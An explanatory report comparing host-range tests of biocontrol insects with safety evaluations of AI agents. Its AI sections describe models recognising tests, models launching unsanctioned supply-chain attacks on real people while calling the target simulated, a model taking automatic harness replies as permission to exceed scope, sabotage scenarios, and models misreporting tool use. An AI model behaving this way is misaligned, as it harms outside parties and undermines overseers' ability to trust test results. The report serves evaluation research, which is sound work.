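Tests of parasitoids and predators began later than tests of insects released to control weeds, partly because neither the public nor scientists saw animals that cannot eat crops as a threat. Hoddle, Warner and colleagues (2014), in *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests*, recall that until recently practitioners thought such tests unnecessary. They considered harm to other insects unimportant and, like the entomologists who released *Compsilura*, saw a broad diet as an advantage.

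In earlier projects, researchers therefore checked only that a parasitoid could develop on the pest, that it did not attack the pest's other parasitoids, and that it would not harm insects released to control weeds.

Researchers can test fewer species when the agent attacks animals, because a colony of caterpillars takes far more work to keep than a shelf of potted plants. Kinship between species is also a weaker guide to host range for these agents than for plant-eaters. Some parasitoids of leaf-mining moths attack up to 40 species from several families, as long as the larva is tunnelling on the underside of the right kind of leaf. If such a parasitoid rejects a few members of one moth family, that may be little evidence of how it would treat the rest.

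Choice tests can also overstate a parasitoid's host range, the opposite of the error with the broom seed beetle. A chemical signal from the normal host can set off egg-laying, and the parasitoid may then lay in other insects in the cage. Some researchers think no-choice tests are more realistic for parasitoids, which probably meet hosts one species at a time in nature. Counting offspring can miss some of the harm, because a parasitoid can kill insects in which it cannot breed, by feeding on them or stinging them repeatedly.

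Laboratory tests have nevertheless given useful results. In New Zealand, researchers compared two wasps introduced against weevil pests by exposing seven native weevil species to them. *Microctonus hyperodae* parasitised four of the species and *Microctonus aethiopoides* five, but *M. hyperodae* parasitised only 3% of the native weevils, compared with 44% for *M. aethiopoides*. *M. hyperodae* also had the smaller host range in the field.

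The tests could not show where the wasps would go. Biologists had assumed that *M. aethiopoides* would stay mainly in alfalfa fields, where its target lived, but it also turned up in alpine areas some distance from any alfalfa, in important habitat for native weevils.

Open-field tests of parasitoids are rare, partly because their hosts move around. Using eggs as hosts avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues studied a wasp that attacks the eggs of the brown marmorated stink bug, an orchard pest. They fastened egg masses of the pest and of four other stink bugs under leaves in infested mulberry and peach orchards. Although the wasps were free to fly elsewhere, they frequently attacked the non-target eggs, as expected from laboratory tests.

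## How AI agents behave in tests and in deployment

Cage tests usually make an insect look more dangerous than it turns out to be. For example, in no-choice tests of a moth proposed for controlling ox-eye daisy, larvae developed at least partly on 11 of 74 non-target plants, according to *Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana*. When egg-laying females were then given a choice between the weed and ten of those 11 plants, they laid eggs on five of the ten in cages but on only two in an open field. Because cage tests mostly err by overstating the danger, a regulator can treat a clean no-choice result as good evidence of safety and a bad one as a reason for further tests.

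In a sandbox, an AI model may behave better than usual because it recognises a test, or worse than usual because it concludes that nothing around it is real. Unless testers know which happened, they can't tell whether a result understates or overstates the danger.

### When a model recognises a test

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguish evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its behaviour is being judged, from simulation awareness, its recognition that its surroundings are artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* how the two could bias results in opposite directions. A model that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, so the test understates how often it would misbehave elsewhere. A model that thinks a server is fake may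 attack it when it would have left a real one alone, so the test overstates the danger. A model can also have one kind of awareness without the other. For example, cybersecurity exercises often run on simulated systems, so a model may correctly conclude that its target is fake without suspecting that anyone is judging its behaviour.

Some experimental evidence suggests that evaluation awareness affects how models behave. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues tested models for covert misbehaviour and found that explicit reasoning about being evaluated could reduce it, while removing that reasoning could increase it. When Abdelnabi and Salem artificially shifted models' awareness of tests, the effect on safety-related behaviour varied between models in both size and direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which describes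 their work, also cites evidence that what a model learned about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely even if it never mentions a test. Searching the model's written reasoning would not reveal this effect.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured how well models recognise tests and which cues reveal a test. They had Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 each act as a research assistant inside an AI company. Each task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. Another language model played the user and made up the results of the tested model's tool calls.

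The institute measured the models' awareness of being tested in two ways. To measure unprompted awareness, it searched their reasoning and output for any mention of a possible test. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned one in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but this is weak evidence that it was unaware, because the institute could not read its reasoning.

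To test prompted awareness, the researchers asked the models directly. Sometimes they showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Other times they loaded one transcript into the model's memory, as if it had just taken part in that interaction, and asked whether it had been an evaluation.

A model might recognise a test because the task is odd or because the environment is unconvincing. To isolate the effect of the environment, Souly and colleagues collected records of real work that institute staff had done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised each job, and the researchers reran the jobs in their simulated environment. Because the tasks matched, only the environment could reveal which jobs were simulated. The models mostly failed to tell the simulated jobs from the real ones. The best model was correct 62% of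 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The sabotage scenarios remained much easier to recognise as tests, even in the same environment, and the models often pointed to the scenarios' sensitive, high-stakes subject matter. Souly and colleagues think some of this is unavoidable, since a model asked to help retrain its own successor could reasonably suspect a test anywhere. They argue that a test still represents deployment fairly well if the same tasks would arouse the same suspicion there. This argument is reasonable for tasks that models already receive, but weaker for rare, high-stakes tasks that nobody has yet given them.

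The method can make awareness look rarer than it is. When the tested model's output shows suspicion, the model running the test can rewind the conversation and try another approach, so the final version may contain no sign of suspicion although an earlier one did. The institute therefore counted mentions separately in the final version, in any version and on average across versions.

### When a model decides that nothing is real

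In July 2026, during one of the institute's own exercises, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on a real person, trying to plant malicious code in software that others would install. The institute then built a test to measure how common this behaviour was. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

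Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did it.

The test setting may have affected both the high figures and the low ones. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning made-up results, which was true, and it might have been more careful on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better in general or have become better at recognizing this kind of test.

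GPT-5.5's zero has a different problem, which is that when the model held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty setting up an account, and not the harm it might do. It might have gone further in an environment with fewer obstacles, just as an insect that never reaches a plant in its cage might damage that plant in the field.

A model may attack a target in a test while saying that the target is fake. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) accept that simulation awareness may have caused some of Astra's attacks, but they give three reasons for concern anyway. Astra sometimes attacked a target that it had earlier described as probably real. It also saw flaws in the simulation that weren't there, and in one case decided that a string must be fake because it was 63 characters long, when it was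 actually 64. Finally, the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the target was real.

Further experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that "this is a simulation" can be an excuse as well as a belief. Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point in the July incident where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code to the software's maintainer. They edited the model's summary of its work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools.

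After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But with all 16 edits in place, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

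Anthropic found something similar when it studied an attack by Mythos 5 in a different exercise. It showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had classified only 1% of the same evidence that way in its reasoning, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*.

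A sandbox may not overstate the danger much if a model uses the idea of a simulation to justify what it was going to do anyway. The model can use the same justification on the live internet, as Mythos 5 did in July. The institute therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

### Forecasts checked against real use

Biologists can compare what an insect did in cage tests with what it did after release. AI developers have rarely published such comparisons. The largest one in this report is from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used past conversations to forecast how a new model would behave.

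Their method, deployment simulation, starts with a sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then measure how often the replies contain each kind of bad behaviour, and the researchers use that rate as the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders check its real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

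The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. These included forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, and dishonesty, such as lying about tool use. The team fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the release but before looking at the real results. It worked out the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

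OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. For release decisions, it may matter more whether a problem is about to get better or worse. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next.

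OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted 7 of the same 13 changes, or 54%. Three of the six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe reply on that topic in the tests, so the tests could not predict a change in either direction. The gap narrowed when the researchers included smaller changes, with deployment simulation correctly predicting 20 of 27 and the existing tests 16.

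Deployment simulation did less well when compared with the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the team's main statistical measure. It did better in the categories that changed a lot, where its predictions were closer in 8 of 11. Developers most need to know about those categories, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

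Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this study, the artificial setting therefore distorted the results more than changes in what users asked for did.

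Replaying real conversations also made the test hard to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional tests.

### Simulated tools and rare harms

All of these forecasts concerned single replies in ChatGPT. The behavior of an AI agent that edits files or sends requests is harder to forecast, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If the new model takes a different step from the old one, the researchers have no recorded result to give it. They could let it act on live systems, but it might do the damage they were trying to predict.

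Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the error rate expected from guessing.

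When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding work through GPT-5.4 with these tools, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real records. This is a good check on the simulation, but because the same model produced the original records, it doesn't show how well the method would forecast the behaviour of a new AI agent, which a developer needs to know before release.

Replaying old conversations is largely unable to detect rare harms. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but that wouldn't help with dangers that arise only because a new model has new tools, since nothing in the old conversations calls for using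 them.

### Lights that were still on

A second comparison of tests with reality used ordinary household lights. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran the same commands in a smart-home simulator and in a real home, where a camera watched the lamps. They wanted to know how often a command that passed in simulation would fail in the home. They call this the false clearance risk:

false clearance risk = Pr(fails in deployment | passes in simulation)

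The vertical bar means "given that". The formula leaves out cases that failed in simulation, because a developer would presumably fix or reject them. For host tests, the equivalent would be the share of the plants judged safe that the insect later attacked.

In an early pilot, the researchers sent five commands to switch a light off and checked the result a tenth of a second later. The simulator passed all five, but the camera showed the light still on each time. In the main trials, the simulator passed all 240 commands, but the camera showed that in 42 of them the lamp had not yet carried out the command. This gives a false clearance risk of 42 ÷ 240, or 17.5%. These failures lasted less than a second, and none of the 240 commands failed once the lamps had time to settle.

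The researchers chose lamps because a lamp that is slow to go out does no harm, whereas they couldn't safely rehearse such failures with a heater. The delay does matter if an AI agent checks the result immediately and bases its next step on it. The 17.5% can't be used as a general failure rate for simulators, because it depends on when somebody checks and what they check. In the same 240 trials, the software reported the wrong state in 20, fewer than the number of failures that showed up on camera.

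Most of these trials used fixed sequences of commands, which made the comparison cleaner. The researchers also ran 32 trials in which an AI agent chose its own actions. The camera recorded 12 short-lived failures, and again none remained after the lamps settled.

Adding a second simulator didn't help. The two simulators gave the same result in every case that both could evaluate, including those in which the real lamp failed. Two sandboxes built on the same assumptions can miss the same failures, much as an insect tested in either of two small cages skips the same stages of searching for a host.

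Zhan and colleagues could predict some of the failures from earlier measurements. They estimated risks from one set of trials and applied the estimates to a set-up they had not yet measured with real devices, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all 11 sessions, their forecasts beat a simpler method that ignored the kind of result at stake. The last eight sessions took place under controlled lighting, and in seven of them a plain table of each device's past delays did better than their forecasts. When they tried the audit in an office and a second home with different equipment, the software's reports were accurate in every trial, although the cameras there were too slow to check for failures of less than a second.

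SimVerity measured whether the lamps responded correctly to commands, but not whether an AI agent damaged anything else. A developer could apply the same formula to off-target effects by taking runs that looked harmless in a sandbox, repeating them on real systems, and counting how many harmed a non-target. This kind of experiment is safe with lamps but not with other people's servers.

### Matching the biological tests to AI tests

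Each of the main host-range tests has a rough counterpart among the AI tests described so far.

| Test of an insect | Nearest test of an AI agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No-choice | Forced single option | A hacking exercise with no solution inside its limits |
| Choice | Free choice | A research task that the model can do properly or sabotage |
| Two-phase, with the weed removed | A task in which permitted routes have already failed | A hacking exercise that starts with a list of failed attempts |
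| Open-field | Supervised live trial | A cybersecurity test with real internet access |
| Survey of wild hosts | Replay of past use | Deployment simulation |

The no-choice test changes meaning the most when it is applied to AI agents instead of insects. A larva on the wrong plant can only eat it or starve, so the test shows what the insect is able to live on. An AI agent given a task with no permitted solution can stop and report that, so the test measures what the agent will do under pressure. A good result also sets a rough upper limit on the danger from an insect, but not from an AI agent, since the agent may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

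The results also depend heavily on how testers set up the exercise. In an Anthropic exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in about 30%. In the institute's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in no more than 1% of runs. The two tests didn't count exactly the same actions, but someone who saw only one would have a very different impression of these models from someone who saw only the other.

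An AI agent's behaviour also depends on the wording of its instructions, a factor with no equivalent in cage tests of biological control agents. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had attacked most often, the institute added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Without that sentence, Astra often asked for permission to act outside the limits. The harness always replied automatically, telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra took this as approval. Some of those attacks might not have happened if a person had been there to refuse. Souly and colleagues note that such automatic replies are standard in harnesses for testing AI agents.

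Free-choice tests share a weakness with choice tests in cages. The broom seed beetle ignored tagasaste while broom was available, and an AI agent may likewise leave other systems alone while its permitted route is open. The institute's case study found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the safety research, and a refusal gives little evidence of whether the model would have sabotaged the work. Biologists have the same problem when an insect touches neither the test plant nor the weed. Souly and colleagues published the refusal rates along with the sabotage results. Testers who leave out refusals could wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

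Nobody has shown that results for AI agents narrow from one test design to the next, as they did for the ox-eye daisy moth, and even tests that share the label "agent safety" can give different results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared three of these tests on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B came first at avoiding harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. Some disagreement is expected because the tests measure different things, but it means a developer can't run only the cheapest test and assume the others would give the same results.

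The open-field test is the hardest to copy for AI agents. Biologists usually run it in the insect's native range, so it adds little risk. An AI agent has no equivalent place, because the live internet is full of the people and systems that the test is meant to protect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the exercise where the model attacked a real person. A supervised live trial would need someone able to stop each harmful action before it took effect, and the model might detect from the supervision that it was being tested.

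OpenAI's simulated tools partly get around this. They can use real network services to produce realistic answers, but they don't carry out any changes the AI agent tries to make. This is a little like the glass tube in which weevils could see and smell a rare plant without touching it. It can show what an AI agent would try to do to a live system, but not how that system, or the people who run it, would respond.

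## How often host-range tests have been wrong

Weed control is the only branch of biological control with enough tested releases to count the mistakes. Hinz and colleagues, whose 2019 review is cited earlier, counted them. They found only four cases in which a biocontrol agent attacked a plant that testers had judged safe, and another 58 in which the agent attacked plants that nobody had tested.

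### What the review counted

The researchers started from a world catalogue of releases of biocontrol agents against weeds, then added earlier reviews, theses, unpublished reports and information from individual researchers. They stopped at releases made in 2008, the year of the latest release they knew of that had led to an attack on a non-target plant. They assumed that newer agents had not yet had time to attack non-target plants, or that any attacks had not yet been published.

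By then, people had deliberately released 457 species of biocontrol agent against weeds, in 1,517 separate releases. Using the same species in another country, from another source or against another weed counted as a separate release. Sixty of the 457 species (13.1%) had attacked non-target plants in the field, and 42 of those had attacked native plants. Non-target attacks had occurred after 122 of the 1,517 releases (8.0%).

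These rates have fallen. Of the species first released before about 1960, 18.2% attacked a non-target, compared with 9.9% of those first released between 1991 and 2008. That drop is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.061). The fall per release, from 14.8% to 5.3%, is much clearer. The share of species that caused sustained attack fell from 12% to 1%, and the only two from the last period were the gorse pod moth and the lantana bug *Aconophora*. Hinz and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from better tests and how much from stricter rules about what people may release.

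Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025) gives a figure of about 5% for biocontrol agents released between 2009 and 2016. Some of that further drop may be temporary, because the newest insects have had the least time to spread and the fewest people looking for them.

The review's counts may be too high or too low. If a country released one insect against four weeds and it later attacked something else, the review counted an attack for each of the four releases. It also includes three cases in which the cause of the damage is uncertain. In one, the review attributes damage to native plants in South Africa to a fly, but a native moth may have caused it. However, many early releases of insects with broad diets probably led to attacks that nobody recorded.

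To study how predictable the attacks were, Hinz and colleagues divided the 122 releases into 132 cases, because some insects attacked different plants in different ways. Of these, 58 were spillover, 43 were sustained attack and 19 were collateral damage. There was too little evidence to classify the other 12. A single case could cover several plant species. Half the cases involved one or two, but about a fifth involved more than six.

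In 70 of the 132 cases (53%), information available before the release gave good reason to expect the attack. In 21 of those 70, people could have foreseen an attack but underestimated its extent. Nearly all of the 21 concerned three weevils on North American thistles, including the thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus*. The other 62 cases were unpredicted, and 58 of them involved plants that were never on the test list.

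Hinz and colleagues conclude that a better choice of test plants could have prevented more than 90% of the unpredicted attacks. This assumes that tests on the attacked plants would have shown they were at risk. That is likely for fiddlewood, the ornamental tree that proved a good host for *Aconophora*, but the review doesn't check the assumption case by case. Test lists seem to have improved. The share of attacks on untested plants dropped from 54% for releases between 1961 and 1990 to 16% for releases between 1991 and 2008.

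### The four false negatives

The strangest of the four cases occurred in India, which released the leaf beetle *Zygogramma bicolorata* against parthenium. In tests before the release, the beetle did not feed on any sunflower variety, and its larvae can't develop on sunflower. In the field, adult beetles ate young sunflower leaves. Researchers later found that parthenium pollen had blown onto the leaves and stimulated the beetles to feed. Cage tests on sunflowers without the pollen would not have shown this effect. The feeding declined along with the weed, and crop yields did not suffer.

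The second was the broom seed beetle, which New Zealand released in 1987 and which later attacked tagasaste. Flowering times partly explain the mistake, as described earlier, but the original quarantine test was also very small. It included tagasaste in only two replicates, both with broom present. In 2001 and 2002, other researchers repeated the work with beetles from New Zealand and from the original collection site in Britain. Beetles from both places laid eggs on tagasaste, even with broom beside it. Because the British beetles did so too, the researchers could rule out that the insect had evolved a taste for tagasaste in New Zealand. They suspect that the first test used too few beetles, or that the way the beetles were kept beforehand affected their choice.

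The mistake with the gorse pod moth was releasing untested Portuguese stock along with the English moths that had passed testing. Six years after the 1992 release, the moth was developing on Scotch broom, tree lupin and other introduced plants of the pea family.

The fourth case was a gall wasp that South Africa released in 1982 against an Australian wattle, *Acacia longifolia*. In choice tests, females tried to lay eggs in the buds of blackwood, a related tree with commercial uses, but no galls developed. After the release, when the wasps became exceptionally numerous, they formed some stunted galls on blackwood. The attacks were brief, and nobody has reported any recently.

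According to Hinz and colleagues, none of the four significantly harmed the plants involved, although the seed beetle and the moth maintain populations on their new hosts. Researchers had run only choice tests on the beetle and the gall wasp. The review therefore recommends using no-choice tests to establish what an insect can eat, and releasing only the population that was tested, though neither rule would have protected the sunflowers.

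Four is probably a minimum. When the records did not show whether researchers had tested a given plant, Hinz and colleagues checked which plants had been tested with other insects against the same weed at about the same time. If that did not help, they assumed that nobody had tested the plant. Wherever that assumption was wrong, they would have counted a false negative as an untested case.

### One record, several error rates

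The same four cases can make host-range tests look nearly perfect or noticeably fallible, depending on what they are divided by.

| What the share measures | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Releases followed by an attack on a plant judged safe | 4 of 1,517 | 0.3% |
| Recorded cases of attack on plants judged safe | 4 of 132 | 3% |
| Cases on tested plants that the tests had missed | 4 of 74 | 5.4% |
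| Recorded cases that were not predictable, tested or not | 62 of 132 | 47% |

Supporters of biological control usually quote the first kind of figure. Müller-Schärer and Schaffner (2020), in *Editorial overview*, call predictions of non-target attack "more than 99% accurate". But many of the 1,517 releases date from years when researchers did no host-range tests or tested only crops. A release without a test can't produce a false negative, so counting such releases makes the tests look more accurate.

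*A global review of target impact and direct nontarget effects* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2020) also mixes up the denominators. It reports that less than 1% of non-target attack fell on plants that had passed their tests, but the share of attacks is 3% on the 2019 figures. "Less than 1%" is right for the share of releases, or for the share of biocontrol agents (4 of 457, or 0.9%).

The third row is the closest to a miss rate, the share of real attacks on tested plants that the tests failed to predict. Its denominator, 74, is the sum of the 70 predictable cases and the four false negatives. Under the review's definitions, these should all be attacks on tested plants, because an attack on an untested plant counts as unpredicted. But 74 is probably too high. The review counts the thistle weevil's attacks as predictable even though researchers had tested only one North American thistle,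 so some of the 70 cases must include plants whose risk could be judged only from their relatives. Removing such cases would raise the miss rate above 5.4%.

There is also an opposite bias, which makes the tests look less accurate than they are. Programmes abandon many insects that attack valued plants in tests, so many correct warnings are never confirmed by attacks in the field. The few misses then look numerous compared with the warnings that are confirmed.

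The last row is for readers who want to know how often a whole programme's predictions were wrong, whatever the reason. It counts the choice of test plants as part of the method. Adding the 21 cases in which people underestimated the extent of the attack would raise the row's count to 83 of 132, or 63%.

None of these rows gives the number that a regulator most wants, which is the chance that an insect will attack a plant that has passed:

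chance of attack on a cleared plant = cleared plants later attacked ÷ all cleared plants the insect could reach

The 5.4% is the share of attacked plants that had passed testing. Working out how often plants that passed were later attacked would require the total number that passed, which nobody has added up. The total could be very large. Researchers tested one beetle, *Gratiana boliviana*, on 123 plant species. If 40 plants had passed for each of the 1,517 releases, there would be about 60,000 passes, and four failures would be less than 0.01% of them.

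That figure would be meaningless, though, because many cleared plants don't grow anywhere near the insect, and several countries often rely on the same tests. More seriously, nobody has gone back to check most of the plants the insect could reach. In the smart-home experiment, a camera recorded the lamp after every command, so the researchers could calculate a false clearance risk. For plants, the number of known failures depends on whether anyone happened to check.

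### Attacks that nobody looked for

New Zealand has probably searched harder for non-target attacks than any other country. Of the 50 weed biocontrol agents it released up to 2008, eight (16%) are known to have attacked a non-target plant. But researchers had systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50. Among those 33, the rate is 24%, nearly twice the worldwide figure of 13.1%. More thorough searching is the simpler explanation for the difference, though the country's releases may have been riskier than average.

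Hinz and colleagues write that records of off-target attack elsewhere often begin with a chance observation. They suspect that low rates in Africa and the Pacific partly reflect a lack of money and trained people to look for attacks, although programmes there also reused insects that had proved safe in other countries.

George Heimpel, a biological control researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Undark that monitoring is scarce because funders will pay to deal with a pest, but have little reason to keep paying once an insect has controlled it.

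Havens, Jolls and colleagues (2019), in *Risks and Rewards*, re-examined the studies behind two favourable reviews. One review had concluded that weed control by insects is effective, and the other, by Suckling and Sforza, that harm to non-target plants is rare and mostly small. Havens and colleagues found both conclusions overstated, because most of the studies either lacked data or had designs that couldn't measure the effects properly.

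Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* reports, from the same project, that fewer than 3% of more than 425 papers both described a study designed well enough to detect a decline in the weed and found a measurable effect on it. The figure combines those two conditions and covers only effects on the weed, so it doesn't show how many studies could have detected harm to other plants.

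The defenders mainly argue that serious harm would be hard to miss. Suckling and Sforza counted 512 biocontrol agents released up to May 2012. They found records of non-target effects for 43, and only four (0.8%) seemed to have reduced a non-target plant's reproduction or numbers across a population. They accept that observers may have missed minor feeding, but think somebody would probably have noticed a plant population in decline. Hinz and colleagues make a similar argument about rare plants, at least for the countries most active in weed control.

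That is plausible for a crop or a well-known tree, but less so for an obscure plant in a place botanists seldom visit. Ecologists could trace the decline of Platte thistle to the thistle weevil because they had been studying the thistle's seeds before the weevil arrived. Two introduced weevils attack another native, Pitcher's thistle, which is on the US list of threatened species. The evidence that they are reducing its numbers comes largely from population models. If ecologists need a model to establish a decline in a protected plant, a decline in an unprotected one could easily go unrecorded.

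Havens and colleagues (2019) concluded that biocontrol should be "less frequent, better regulated, and better monitored". In *Comment on Havens and colleagues (2019)*, Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues (2019) replied that every example of harm cited in that paper came from the first generation of programmes and reveals little about current practice. They also objected that Havens and colleagues had excluded all post-release studies without experimental controls. Controlled studies usually cover only a few sites, while a survey over many sites and more than ten years can reveal trends that a small experiment would miss.

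Modern insects may be safer, as the falling rates suggest, but the examples of harm may also be old because harm takes decades to appear. The thistle weevil entered the United States in 1969 and had reached the Nebraska prairie by 1993, so a study that stopped after 20 years would have missed its best-documented damage.

Critics and defenders both want more monitoring, and the evidence from New Zealand supports each side. The surveys found attacks that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, but Quentin Paynter, who works on weed control there, told Undark that they had found no major impacts on crops or native species. The number of attacks recorded worldwide is therefore very probably too low. It is harder to say whether serious harm is also missing from the record, because New Zealand's plants and insects may not be typical.

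### Fungi and parasitoids

Fungi released against weeds have attacked non-target plants less often than insects have, though their record is shorter. *How good are we at predicting the field host-range of fungal pathogens* (Barton, 2004) reviewed 26 species that seven countries had released since 1971 and found no report of any unexpectedly attacking a non-target plant. Several had infected non-target plants in tests but were never found on those plants outdoors, so the tests had overestimated their host range. By 2008 the number of species released had risen to 29, and Hinz and colleagues found a recorded attack on a non-target plant by only one, a rust fungus.

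Nobody has made a comparable count of false negatives for parasitoids and predators, because so few were tested before release. Researchers can still test an insect afterwards to see whether the result would have given a warning. They did this in New Zealand with *Microctonus aethiopoides*, the wasp that later turned up in alpine areas. *Using Genomic Data to Infer Evolutionary Processes in the Asexual Parasitoid* reports that the wasp's Moroccan strain was introduced in 1982 to control the lucerne weevil, a pest of alfalfa.

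The laboratory comparison described earlier ranked this wasp as more dangerous to native weevils than its relative *M. hyperodae*, and their host ranges in the field matched that ranking. A similar test in 1982 would therefore probably have shown that native weevils were at risk. But the comparison covered only two wasps, and random guessing would rank two wasps correctly half the time.

The same species shows how much strains can differ. After another pest, the clover root weevil, appeared in New Zealand in 1996, researchers tried the Moroccan strain on it in quarantine. The strain failed because the weevil's defences enclosed and killed the wasp's eggs and larvae. A strain from Ireland worked, and New Zealand released it in 2006 after extensive quarantine studies. According to *Severe Insect Pest Impacts on New Zealand Pasture*, the two strains also reproduce differently, since Irish females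 need no males. As with the gorse pod moth, a host test on one strain would have been a poor guide to the other.

### Safe insects that a test would exclude

False positives are even harder to count than false negatives. If regulators refuse an insect, it stays in quarantine, and nobody finds out whether it would have done any harm. *Successes we may not have had* looks instead at five successful weed programmes in the United States and concludes that, in all five cases, the biocontrol agents would probably not get a permit under the standards of 2014.

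The oldest case is a leaf beetle released in 1945 against St John's wort. In California, it reduced more than 800,000 hectares of the weed to less than 1% of that area. Later tests for Canada showed that the beetle could complete its life cycle on two native relatives and a popular garden plant. It went on to attack the garden plant and one native species in California. The native species has remained common, and nurseries still sell the garden plant.

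A second example is the beetle *Gratiana boliviana*, which eats tropical soda apple, a weed of Florida pastures. In cages, females laid an average of 68 eggs on the weed and 0.2 on eggplant, and a few larvae grew to adulthood on eggplant in Argentina. Researchers then searched 30 unsprayed eggplant fields in South America and found no beetles. Florida grows several thousand acres of eggplant, and nobody there has reported any damage from the beetle. It may save the state $3 million to $8 million a year.

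The other three are a mite that attacks field bindweed, a pair of leaf beetles that attack purple loosestrife and a weevil that attacks Dalmatian toadflax. The mite reproduced on all nine native relatives of bindweed that researchers offered it, including two that federal law protects. In quarantine, the loosestrife beetles fed heavily on crepe myrtle, an ornamental tree. California at first refused to admit them, but allowed releases in the north of the state after a field experiment in Oregon showed that serious damage to crepe myrtle stopped within about 30 metres of infested loosestrife. The toadflax weevil can develop on several native plants that researchers had not originally tested, including one that Ohio lists as endangered.

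Of these cases, only *Gratiana* is a false positive in the strict sense, as far as anyone knows. The St John's wort beetle and the loosestrife beetles did attack plants that the tests had flagged, but without lasting harm. For the mite and the toadflax weevil, the question is still partly open, because they had barely encountered the plants most at risk. Most of the mite's vulnerable hosts grow only in California, which never allowed its release. Because the ban worked, the mite's clean record there is only weak evidence that the tests were wrong.

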